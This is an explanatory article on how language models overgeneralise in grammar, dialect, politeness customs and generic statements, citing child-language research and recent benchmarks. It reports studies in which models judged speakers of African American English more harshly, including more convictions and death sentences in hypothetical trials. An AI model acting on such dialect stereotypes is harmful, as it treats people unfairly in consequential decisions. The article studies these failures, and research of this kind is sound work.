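# Overgeneralisation in language models: missed distinctions of language, culture and context

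## What does it mean for a language model to overgeneralise?

Overgeneralisation means applying a pattern that fits most cases to a case it does not fit. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, overgeneralise when they translate an idiom word for word, or when they give standard advice to someone whose circumstances make it useless. The term, which predates language models, comes from research on how children acquire language, as *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) notes. Researchers in that field also call the error overregularisation.

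### The child who says "goed"

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but about 180 are irregular. For example, "come" becomes "came", "teach" becomes "taught", "go" becomes "went", and "cut" stays the same. Small children who have learned to add "-ed" sometimes add it to irregular verbs too and say "goed" or "comed", often after saying "went" and "came" correctly for a long time.

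Children cannot be copying these forms from their parents, who almost never use them. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, list other signs of the same productive habit. Children coin verbs such as "broomed", and when an experimenter tells them about a man who likes to "rick" and asks what he did yesterday, they readily answer "ricked". Correction seems to have little effect. One child said that a teacher "holded the baby rabbits", and kept saying "holded" even after an adult had twice used "held" in reply.

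Children make errors like "goed" less often than the fame of the error suggests. Across 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from 83 children, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992) found a median error rate of 2.5%, roughly steady from the age of two into the school years. The wrong forms never outnumber the correct ones, and the more often a parent uses an irregular form, the less often the child gets it wrong. The monograph's explanation is that children store "went" in memory as a separate item, and recalling it blocks the rule "add -ed". When recall fails, the rule produces "goed". Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say “breaked”?*, calls the rule a default because it applies whenever no stored form is found. Adults do the same with rare verbs, and many say "strived" because "strove" is hard to recall.

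Maratsos, in *More overregularizations after all*, disputes the mechanism. On his account, a child who has learned "went" may go on treating "goed" as an acceptable alternative until they have heard "went" often enough to reject "goed". He argues that low overall error rates are compatible with this, because common verbs dominate the counts and a child could stop overregularising a common verb too quickly for occasional recordings to catch the errors. He also points to a boy called Abe, who overregularised far more than the other children with long records, and attributes Abe's errors to the general course of his learning rather than to poor recall. Both sides agree that children sometimes produce the regular form even after they have learned the correct one.

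Saying "goed" does not prove that a child has a rule in any strict sense. Marcus acknowledges that Rumelhart and McClelland's neural network, which had no explicit rules, only connections of varying strength, made the same kind of error. "Pattern" is therefore a safer word than "rule" for what a learner overextends, and it also suits language models, which are neural networks too.

### How a language model learns its patterns

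A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, and over many sentences the predictions come to favour "right", "around" or "back". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and lasts weeks or months.

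The result is a base model, which continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if the input is laid out as a conversation and the model writes the assistant's next line. In post-training, developers then train the model on example answers, reward the responses they prefer and penalise the ones they do not. Some of these rewards follow human preferences, while others, in fields such as mathematics and programming, depend on whether the answer is correct.

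Neither stage can cover every request in advance, because people can combine words in endless ways and much of what they type is new. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes a hypothetical model that does not generalise at all. It would reproduce the continuations it had seen for any passage in its training text and guess at random for anything else. Real models memorise some of their training examples, but a memorised passage is little help with a new question.

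The training text does not determine how a model should generalise from it, either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states that logic alone forces no relation between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not, so every prediction rests on some assumption about how the two connect, called an inductive bias. A learner that has met only "walk, walked" and "talk, talked" could conclude that all verbs take "-ed", that verbs ending in "-alk" do, or that these two do and nothing follows about the rest. All three conclusions fit the evidence. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that language models without inductive biases could at best repeat their training data. Going beyond the evidence is therefore not a defect in itself, and the same rule that produces the correct "ricked" also produces the incorrect "goed".

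### The parts of the definition

Every overgeneralisation involves a class of cases, such as English verbs, and a pattern that holds for most of the class, such as adding "-ed" to form the past tense. It also involves an exception, which belongs to the class but does not follow the pattern. The error is giving the exception the default answer, which follows the pattern and ignores the details of the case. People state many other patterns in sentences that tolerate exceptions, such as "birds fly", where the class is birds, the pattern is flight and a penguin is an exception.

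Every part of the description is necessary. "Rick" is a regular verb, so "ricked" is not an error. Writing "gwent" for "went" is an error, but it does not come from following a common pattern.

Exceptions can involve sentence structure as well as single words. *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023) studies the English passive, which most verbs with an object allow. The verb "last" is an exception, so people don't turn "The vacation lasted five days" into "Five days were lasted by the vacation". The paper argues that a full test of a learner should check whether it extends a pattern where people do and avoids extending it where they don't.

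Researchers who work with artificial tasks have made the idea exact. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) starts from a task in which a rule fixes the right answer for every item, and then changes the answers for a random set of items, C, which become the exceptions. The model trains on a larger set, A, that contains both C and the regular items. Let acc(X) stand for the share of items in X on which the model gives the rule's original answer. The model overgeneralises if

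acc(C) ≥ acc(A \ C),

where A \ C is the set of regular items. In words, the model follows the rule on the exceptions at least as often as it does on everything else. That is a high bar. The children in the 1992 monograph, who regularised about one irregular form in forty, would come nowhere near it, and yet they are the standard example of the phenomenon. The paper also has a graded version, which looks at how far apart the two accuracies are, and this is closer to ordinary usage.

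*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) treats overgeneralisation as a sign that a learner prefers rules to memorisation, not simply as a fault. It adds that more overgeneralisation is not necessarily better, since an ideal model would handle both regular cases and exceptions.

"Most of the class" also needs care, because a default in the psychologist's sense can be a minority pattern. Marcus points out that the German plural ending "-s" applies to fewer than a tenth of German nouns but still behaves as the default, appearing on names and borrowed words, and that German-speaking children often overuse it. With language models, "most" is also ambiguous, since a custom can prevail in most of the text a model trains on but in only a minority of the world's households.

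### What overgeneralisation is not

A model may give the default answer because it has no other information. Suppose a user asks which day the shops close in a certain mountain village, and the model answers "Sunday". The right answer is Tuesday, but the training data does not mention the village's shops and the user has given no information about them, so the error comes from ignorance. Sunday was a sensible guess, though the model should have presented it as one. If the user had pasted in a notice from the village council announcing the Tuesday closing, the same answer would be overgeneralisation, because it would have taken no account of evidence that the village was an exception. An observer who sees only the word "Sunday" cannot tell whether the model was ignorant or overgeneralised without testing it further. The child's earlier use of "went" rules out ignorance in her case, because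 it shows that she knew the word.

Bias, in the everyday sense, is a consistent lean in one direction, and it does not always come from overgeneralising. A model that compares two equally good job applications and always prefers the one the user pasted first is biased, but its preference need not come from a pattern that holds for most job applications. Other biases do come from applying a pattern too broadly, as when a model writes "she" for every nurse, including one the user has just introduced as Martin. *Language Model Behavior* suggests that harmful social biases in general can be read as overgeneralisations of patterns in the training text, which fits the nurse example but not the job applications.

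Computer scientists also use "bias" neutrally. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) cites Mitchell's early definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Every learner that predicts anything new is biased in this sense. The review adds that such a bias is not always useful, because some of the available generalisations get every new case wrong. A learner that picked one of those would arguably be no better off than one that never generalised beyond its examples.

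Sometimes a request does not say which case applies. Suppose a user asks an assistant to enter a dentist's appointment for 03/04, which Americans read as 4 March and Britons as 3 April. If nothing in the conversation indicates which date is meant, a model that picks the more common reading is not overgeneralising, because there is no exception to miss, although it would be better to ask. But if the user has mentioned that the dentist is in Leeds, entering 4 March is overgeneralisation.

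Undergeneralisation is the opposite failure, in which a model fails to use a real pattern. Suppose a shop's returns policy covers all footwear, and a model applies it correctly to shoes and sandals but tells a customer with boots that it doesn't know whether they can be returned. The pure memoriser described earlier is the extreme case. *Language Model Behavior* places at the other extreme a model that always produces the most frequent word, such as "the", whatever came before. The two failures often occur together. "Goed" is an overuse of "-ed" and also a failure to use "went", and the survey suggests that many overgeneralisations in language models may arise in this way, when a model fails to apply a narrower pattern that would have refined the broad one.

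### Language, culture and context

The detail that makes a case exceptional may lie in the language itself. Most sentences mean roughly what their words add up to, but "It's raining cats and dogs" means that it is raining heavily, and a literal translation could mislead a foreign reader. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* observes that a model has to interpret the phrase and its context as a whole, rather than piece by piece, to get the meaning right.

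In other cases, the model's language is correct but it follows the wrong custom. Suppose a user wants a formal letter to Nagy Katalin, at an address in Budapest, and the model begins it "Dear Ms Katalin". English names put the family name last, and this order will be by far the most common in the training data of a model trained largely on English text. Hungarians put the family name first, so the letter should begin "Dear Ms Nagy". The user did not explain this, but the Budapest address suggested that the name might be in Hungarian order.

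Finally, context means the facts of the particular request. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith discuss the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". That is good advice for many people, but it does not help a woman who writes that she saw her therapist this morning and would now like help wording a birthday message to her estranged brother. Askell and Carlsmith think that training a model to follow such a rule even where it does not serve the person could also teach the model a general habit of self-protection. They grant that firm rules are easier to predict and check, and that they make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. Where mistakes would be severe, a developer may reasonably accept some answers that do not fit the request.

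A single request can involve distinctions of language, culture and context. Suppose someone asks for help with an email in Korean to a senior colleague. The verb endings have to match the register, the level of formality, politeness and tone that suits the situation. Custom determines how much deference a junior owes a senior. And if the user has mentioned that the two have been close friends since school, the usual deferential email may be wrong.

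## Which distinctions within a language do models miss?

### Word forms

The English past tense was a test case for neural networks decades before chatbots. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network learned regular and irregular verbs in the same way, by adjusting the connections between the sounds of a verb and the sounds of its past tense. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued instead for two systems, memory for irregular forms and a default rule for the rest, and called this theory "words and rules".

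Invented words were important evidence, because nobody can have memorised their forms. Some people give "splung" as the past tense of the made-up verb "spling", by analogy with "fling" and "flung". Pinker accepted that memory for irregular verbs works partly by resemblance, as a network does. But he pointed out that people extend irregular patterns far less often than they overuse "-ed". He also noted that networks sometimes produced bizarre forms for regular verbs, such as "membled" for "mailed".

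In 1958, before the debate began, Jean Berko ran the best-known experiment with invented words. She told children that a small creature was a "wug", showed them two of the creatures, and asked them to finish the sentence "Now there are two ...". A child who answers "wugs" is extending a pattern, like the children who said "ricked". Researchers now give the same test to language models.

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, used a written wug test, which asks for the plurals of invented nouns, to compare six models with 40 native speakers each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. They made 30 nouns per language by changing the first consonant of real ones, so that "cucumber" became "mucumber". People gave the expected plural 84.8% of the time in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in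 Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. BERT, an early model not designed for conversation, failed almost completely. The other five, which included ChatGPT-4 and Grok 3, did about as well as people overall and better than people in English. Four of them made no mistakes in Spanish. All these models are now old, so their scores don't show how well current models perform, but their errors are still instructive.

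Models and people both made the error of giving "sungi" as the plural of "sungus". Most English nouns take "-s" or "-es", but "sungi" follows the pattern of a small group of nouns like "fungus". This is the reverse of "goed", which applies a regular rule to an irregular verb. The researchers marked "sungi" wrong, which seems a little harsh, since the similarity to "fungus" gives people a reason to say it.

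The Catalan errors are closer to "goed". Catalan nouns usually add "-s" in the plural, but "camí" ("path") becomes "camins". Both people and models sometimes applied the general pattern to the invented noun "famí", giving "famís" instead of the expected "famins". They also wrote "fronjes" as the plural of "fronja", although Catalan spelling changes "j" to "g" before "e".

The models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. This order matched the number of speakers better than the complexity of the grammar. Pantelidou and colleagues used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text, which they acknowledge is rough. Basque has six times as many Wikipedia articles as Swahili, though it has about 800,000 speakers and Swahili has 150 million. Four languages are also very few for telling whether the amount of training text or the complexity of the grammar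 explains the order.

A wug test mainly shows whether a learner extends a pattern far enough. To test whether the learner also knows where to stop, researchers need real exceptions, because an invented word has no established irregular form to get wrong.

### Verbs that resist a construction

English speakers reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting", but it is not obvious how they learn that the verb "last" sounds wrong in the passive. They have never heard that sentence, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because few have ever heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" and they accept it.

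Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, first measured how English speakers judge such sentences. Participants rated active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a slider from "completely unacceptable" (0) to "completely acceptable" (100). The passive scored on average 8.9 points lower than the active for ordinary action verbs such as "push" and "drop", and 61.9 points lower for "last", "take" and "require" when used about time. Participants rated the passives of "emit", "radiate" and similar verbs nearly as highly as the actives, although linguists had listed these verbs as exceptions.

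The researchers then trained small language models from scratch on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker has heard by adolescence. They compared the probability each model gave to the active and passive versions of a sentence. The models' preference for the active correlated closely with the human one across verbs, at 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. A much simpler model that only counted sequences of up to three words reached 0.68. A fairly small network can therefore learn these exceptions from ordinary text, without anyone marking a sentence as wrong.

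To find out which clues the models had used, Leong and Linzen edited the training text. In one version, they made a verb that normally allows the passive appear in the passive much less often. In another, they gave a verb that resists the passive the kinds of subject and object that action verbs usually have. They found that how often a verb appears in the active rather than the passive and whether the action changes the verb's object contributed independently. Neither clue alone accounted for the full difference between the verbs.

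"Donate" is another exception. People say "She gave the library the books" and "She donated the books to the library", but "She donated the library the books" sounds wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested 14 base models on 120 combinations of verb and construction. Their measure was surprisal,

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | the preceding words),

which is large when a model gives a word a low probability. Each additional bit of surprisal means that the probability has halved. In LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023, verbs with a strong restriction like that of "donate" had 2.41 bits more surprisal per word in the unusual construction than in the usual one. For verbs that allow both constructions, such as "give", the gap was 0.33 bits.

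These gaps correlated well with people's judgements, and more strongly in larger models, from 0.61 for the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) to 0.83 for the largest LLaMA-2. Guo and colleagues attribute the learning to competition between forms. A learner often hears "donate the books to the library" where "donate the library the books" would also work, and this counts against the missing form. Verbs of similar frequency but with no single rival form showed much weaker restrictions, 0.91 bits against 2.36. This is evidence against the idea that hearing a verb often is enough to stop a learner from using it in new ways.

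All these models are small or old by current standards, and the tests are in English, the language with the most training text. Within those limits, the results are evidence that language models can learn exceptions.

### Faulty sentences that look right

Judging a single sentence, as a proofreader must, is harder than choosing between two. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS, tests models on the harder task in 30 languages, from English to Fijian and Dzongkha. Professional linguists wrote 100 sentences for each language, half of them faulty, on points of grammar that English does not have. The model is given one sentence at a time and has to classify it as having grammar or spelling issues or not.

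One published example is a Finnish sentence meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", with the wrong ending on the word for Thailand. Three of the five models that the linguists used while writing the test accepted it. Finnish expresses "to" or "into" with an ending, and a long word that ends in a long vowel usually takes "-seen", so "vapaa" ("free") becomes "vapaaseen". But the one-syllable word "maa" ("land") becomes "maahan", and compounds ending in "maa" follow the same pattern. "Thaimaa" ("Thailand") should therefore become "Thaimaahan", but the sentence has "Thaimaaseen", the form it would take if it were an ordinary long word.

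In a Czech example, the verb "vyvarovat se" ("to avoid") appears with the dative case instead of the genitive it needs. The dative goes with "vyhnout se", a verb with almost the same meaning.

M-GATE's main score, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing. Since half the sentences are faulty, the score is roughly the share of faulty sentences a model flags, plus the share of correct sentences it passes, minus 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 53 models, at 0.36, flagging 78% of the faulty sentences and passing 58% of the correct ones. The only other model to score above 0.3 was Claude Fable 5. The average model flagged 44% of the faulty sentences and passed 54% of the correct ones, which is no better than guessing.

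Models can do badly on this test and still translate well. M-GATE also has models translate English sentences into another language and back, and checks whether the meaning stays the same. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort had the best translation score but scored only 0.18 on grammar.

These scores are low partly because the linguists selected difficult sentences. They kept a sentence only if it fooled at least two of the five models they were testing against, and the final set consists of the hardest sentences they found. When Burkert and colleagues used sentences that they had not selected for difficulty, models that had been near chance scored between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.94 and GPT-5.5 at 0.90. M-GATE therefore shows that models have blind spots, many of them shared across models, but it does not measure how often a user would run into one. The tests ran from March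 to July 2026 and did not cover later models.

The models also leaned slightly towards accepting sentences, flagging 45% of a set in which half were faulty. Selection may have affected this figure too, but there is other evidence for the tendency. In most languages, the linguists found it harder to write correct sentences that models would reject than faulty ones that models would accept.

A one-word answer cannot show whether a model that accepts "Thaimaaseen" is overgeneralising. The model might have extended the pattern for long words, or it might have met the mistake in text by Finns who make it. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models treat errors as normal when those errors are common in the training text. Extra reasoning before answering helped most models, raising GPT-5.5's score from −0.07 to 0.18, but it lowered Mistral Small 4's score by 0.28.

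### When models generalise too little

If models always generalised too far, they should do badly at puzzles that depend on working out exactly how far a pattern extends. The International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, sets such puzzles. Contestants get a few translated sentences from a language they have almost certainly never seen, and have to work out the rules and apply them to new sentences.

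For *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual problems from the 2026 olympiad, which were previously unpublished. Members of the official jury graded selected answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth. The lowest gold-medal score was 70. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Taking the best answer to each task from four mid-sized open models gave a combined score of only 20.3, below the threshold for an honourable mention.

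Familiarity with the languages does not seem to explain the success. When the researchers removed the names of the languages and the background information, Claude's automatic score fell by three points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

Even so, the jury noticed that the frontier models missed broad patterns that some students had found. In the problem on Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, no model isolated the element "-a-", which appears in sentences about the more distant past. Gemini divided two Komnzo verbs in the wrong place and then needed an extra sound change to explain the result. In a problem on Yélî Dnye colour words, Gemini's early answers explained the formation of the words incorrectly, but it gave the right explanation when a later question addressed this directly. Some weaker systems wrote that the verb "typically" follows the subject in a language where it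 always does in the data given.

That is undergeneralisation, so models do not always generalise too far. They may rely too heavily on patterns that are very common in their training text and too little on patterns they have only just seen. An English plural or a Finnish case ending occurs an enormous number of times in the training text, while the Komnzo "-a-" occurred in a handful of sentences in the question. Sánchez and colleagues also suspect that models have trouble generalising from sparse data.

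However, this may be partly because the researchers asked for a separate explanation with each task, so the models had less reason than a student to look for one analysis that covered the whole problem. The comparison also rests on the jury's impressions of a few systems in a single contest.

### African American English

Dialects make it harder to say what is correct, because a form that breaks the rules of the standard language may follow the rules of a dialect. More than 30 million people speak African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. "He be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is working now. An editor who changes "he be working" to "he is working" wrongly applies a rule of standard English and changes the meaning.

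*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether models favour the standard language in this way. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English, had a model translate them into standard American English, and split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation. Six open models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, then chose between the two continuations. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

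People often switch between varieties, so one such choice proves little, but all six models favoured the standard continuation overall, even after an opening in the dialect. Features of sentence structure triggered this preference most strongly, above all negative concord, in which two negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". Schools teach a well-known rule of Standard English against this.

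Dialect also affected how the models judged the mood of a tweet. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of pairs got different labels (positive, negative or neutral) for the dialect and standard English versions. The translation could have caused some of these differences, so the researchers also looked at tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back into the dialect. Even among these, Gemma 3 gave the standard version a different label about 13% of the time.

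Research that the paper cites found that unwanted corrections hurt Black users, but that they also wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses African American English. It does not follow, then, that a model should answer in the dialect whenever a user writes in it.

A more serious problem is that models judge speakers by their dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and describe the speaker. Without mentioning race, they gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and another beginning "I am so happy", and asked what the writer was like. The results were similar when the tweets were not paired.

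Twelve models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

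Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were biased against any unusual English. They tried other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against deviations from the standard could explain the results.

Larger models processed African American English better but showed more of this hidden prejudice, so understanding a dialect better does not make a model treat its speakers more fairly. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, described African Americans much more positively than its predecessor GPT-3, which was not, when asked about them directly. But its associations with the dialect had not significantly improved.

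Repeating this stereotype fits the definition of overgeneralisation only loosely. The stereotype never described most speakers of African American English, so the model is not applying a true generalisation to an exception. Any pattern is in what people have written about these speakers, and the model extends it to someone whose tweet gives no grounds for it.

The models in that study are now old, but later work has not shown that the problem is gone. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models linked stereotypical traits more strongly to African American English when they saw both versions of a tweet together than when they saw each one alone. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly. Labelling the dialects made the bias worse, which is surprising because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were most positive when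 the prompt named the group.

A lack of training text may contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic quality filters remove it. It also cites findings that reward models, which score answers during post-training, are on average 4% less accurate on text in the dialect and often rate it lower.

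### Taarof and honorifics

A sentence can also be grammatical, friendly and in the right dialect but still be the wrong thing to say. In taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness, people make offers they expect others to refuse, and refuse things they expect to accept later.

Suppose a taxi in Tehran arrives at its destination and the driver says "Be my guest this time". The driver is being polite, and the passenger should decline and insist on paying. A passenger who took the offer literally would mistakenly thank him and get out without paying. Every word of the offer has its normal meaning, but the passenger needs to know that, in this setting, an offer of a free ride is usually a courtesy.

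Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built 450 role-play scenarios of this kind, each with a description of the expected behaviour based on academic and cultural sources. Five native speakers with relevant expertise reviewed the scenarios. Taarof is appropriate in 70% of them and inappropriate in the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and it agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 50.

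The five models, all from 2024, behaved appropriately in only 34% to 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof, compared with 76% to 93% of those that did not. People also responded to a smaller set of scenarios. Where taarof was appropriate, native Persian speakers met the expectation 81.8% of the time, people of Iranian heritage 60.0%, and people with no Iranian background 42.3%. The models therefore did about as well as people with no Iranian background, and both tended to take offers at face value.

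An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but in situations that called for taarof, only 41.7% of its replies were right. A developer who checked only for general politeness would have missed the problem.

The rule that Iranians refuse the first offer has exceptions, which depend on who is offering what to whom, so a model that always applied it would still make mistakes. In one scenario, a boss getting up for coffee offers an employee some, and the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee brings a traditional drink from her own culture to a meeting and offers the chief executive some. The chief executive should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful.

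Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33.1 percentage points. The English prompts had all said that the scene was in Iran, but removing that detail barely changed the larger models' scores. These models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that they used when prompted in Persian but not when an English prompt mentioned Iran.

Some correct answers were based on the wrong reasons. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of scenarios when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man. In one reply it refused a female friend's offer to pay for dinner, as taarof requires, but explained that in its culture men pay for the meal. Taarof requires the same refusal whoever is offering, and the model's stereotype would have given it no reason to refuse a male friend.

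Honorifics build similar distinctions into grammar. In Korean, a question to a close friend might be "bap meogeosseo?", while the same question to a grandfather would be "jinji deusyeosseoyo?", with a different noun, a different verb and a respectful ending. English uses "Have you eaten?" for both, so a model translating from English has to infer the relationship from context. A test that translates the sentence into Korean and back will not detect a wrong inference, because both Korean versions return as "Have you eaten?". M-GATE's translation task works this way. Burkert and colleagues chose to score only whether the meaning survives, not register, so a high score does not show that a model would address the grandfather properly.

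## Do models turn "usually" into "always"?

A model can get the words, dialect and politeness of a sentence right and still misjudge how many cases the sentence covers. Linguists call a sentence like "Birds fly" a generic. It contains no "all", "most" or "some", so readers have to infer how many birds it describes. A learner that reads it as "all birds fly" will wrongly conclude that penguins fly.

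### Why "birds fly" is true

A single flightless bird makes "all birds fly" false, but the generic "birds fly" remains true despite penguins. A generic doesn't mean "most" either. People reject "Canadians are right-handed", though most Canadians are, and accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", though very few mosquitoes do. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true although only mature, fertile females lay them, while "ducks are female" sounds wrong, even though at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs.

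Leslie (2012) argues that these judgements depend on the content of the statement as well as on how common the property is. People accept a generic more readily when the property is characteristic of the kind, such as laying eggs for ducks, or when it is dangerous or otherwise striking, such as carrying a disease.

Generics also interfere with how people understand "all". *Do all ducks lay eggs?* (Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg, 2011) found that adults often judged "all ducks lay eggs" to be true even though they knew that only females do, an error called the generic overgeneralisation effect. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants accepted the sentence about half the time, and that those who had just agreed that male ducks do not lay eggs still accepted it on almost 20% of trials.

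Some participants may have answered "yes" because they didn't think of the males, and others because they understood "all ducks" as "all kinds of duck", which makes the sentence true. Even so, people seem to rely on the generic when they should be checking whether the statement is true of every member of the group. This can do more harm when the generic is about a social group and someone applies it to an individual.

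### From "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs"

Language models learn from text written by people who make this mistake, so researchers have looked for it in models too. *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reported that early models moved from "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs". Allaway and colleagues objected that the paper had also counted "some ducks lay eggs", a true statement, as evidence of the mistake.

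The researchers needed many exceptions for their own tests. What counts as an exception depends on emphasis. A penguin is an exception to "birds can fly", but if someone says "BIRDS can fly" to correct a child who thinks squirrels can, the exceptions are other flying animals, such as bats. The researchers wrote logical definitions for these readings and used them to generate about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics.

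They then tested four models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small version of LLaMA-2. In the main test, each model was given generics about animals with a blank in front and had to list the five best quantifiers to fill it. The researchers counted "all" or "every" as overgeneralisation. Mentioning an exception first, such as "penguins cannot fly", made GPT-4 list these words much less often. It made GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 list them more often, whereas people become more careful when reminded of an exception such as male ducks. But these lists are weak evidence of overgeneralisation, since a model can include "all" without ranking it first.

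The second test is more convincing. Three of the models answered separate yes-or-no questions about the "all" version of a generic and about an exception to it. The GPT models rejected the "all" statement and accepted the exception for 71% of the generics. For about 2%, they accepted the "all" statement and rejected the exception, possibly because they lacked information about it. A lack of information cannot explain most of the remaining cases, in which they accepted both statements, for instance that all birds can fly and that penguins cannot.

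Allaway and colleagues also asked models about invented animals. If sheep have horns and a Yeb is a sheep, does a Yeb have horns? Models generally inferred that it does, as people do. They were less consistent when the question also mentioned an exception, such as sheep whose horns had been removed for safety.

All four models are now old. The results show that the effect can occur in a language model, but not how often it occurs in current ones.

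### Does Tweety fly?

Reading generics correctly matters most when someone draws a conclusion from them. Suppose a model is told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. It can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but only provisionally. If it is then told that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins are birds that don't fly, the two generics conflict. The one about penguins takes precedence because it concerns the narrower class, so the model should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

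Classical logic does not allow a conclusion to be withdrawn in this way. If a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Γ, it also follows from Γ together with any further premises Δ. Suppose Γ is "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", φ is "Tweety flies", and Δ is "Tweety is a penguin" and "penguins don't fly". Reasoning from generics has to let Δ cancel φ. A reasoner that took "birds fly" to mean "all birds fly" would reach a contradiction, concluding that Tweety flies because it is a bird and doesn't fly because it is a penguin.

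A good reasoner also has to recognise when two generics conflict and neither is narrower than the other. If Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both, nothing follows about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of this kind, including the penguin and Nixon cases. They used both real categories and invented ones, such as "zarpies", to check that models were following the form of the argument. On the patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time and GPT-4 93.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the best models from 2024 and earlier could handle exceptions when the premises stated them.

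The models did worse at saying how certain a conclusion was. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked the 28 models whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It does not, because Chuck could be an exception, but it would if the first premise were "All cats are cute". For this form of argument, the models answered "yes" about 75% of the time in both cases, so the word "all" made no difference on average.

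That looks like reading "cats" as "all cats", but some models may instead have tended to answer "yes", or failed to distinguish "follows deductively" from "is reasonable to infer". The study did not test people on the same questions, and many of them might also miss the technical meaning of "deductively".

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering often lowered its accuracy. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. In some of the faulty reasoning, the model assumed that an exception refuted the generic, as it would refute an "all" statement.

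### What makes a generic acceptable to a model?

If models read generics as "all" statements, they should reject "mosquitoes carry malaria". In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026, to find out what the models' judgements of generics depend on.

They started from a formula that Ryu, Yang and Park had fitted to human ratings of sentences such as "ducks lay eggs":

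A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C).

A is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to +3. P is prevalence, the chance from 0 to 100 that a member of the kind has the property. C is cue validity, or how strongly the property points to that kind rather than to similar ones, from −3 to +3. A mane points strongly to a lion, while being male does not.

The last term means that prevalence matters less when a property is distinctive. Raising prevalence from 0 to 100 adds 4 points to acceptability if C is 0, but only 1 point if C is 3. A rare but distinctive property can therefore still make a good generic.

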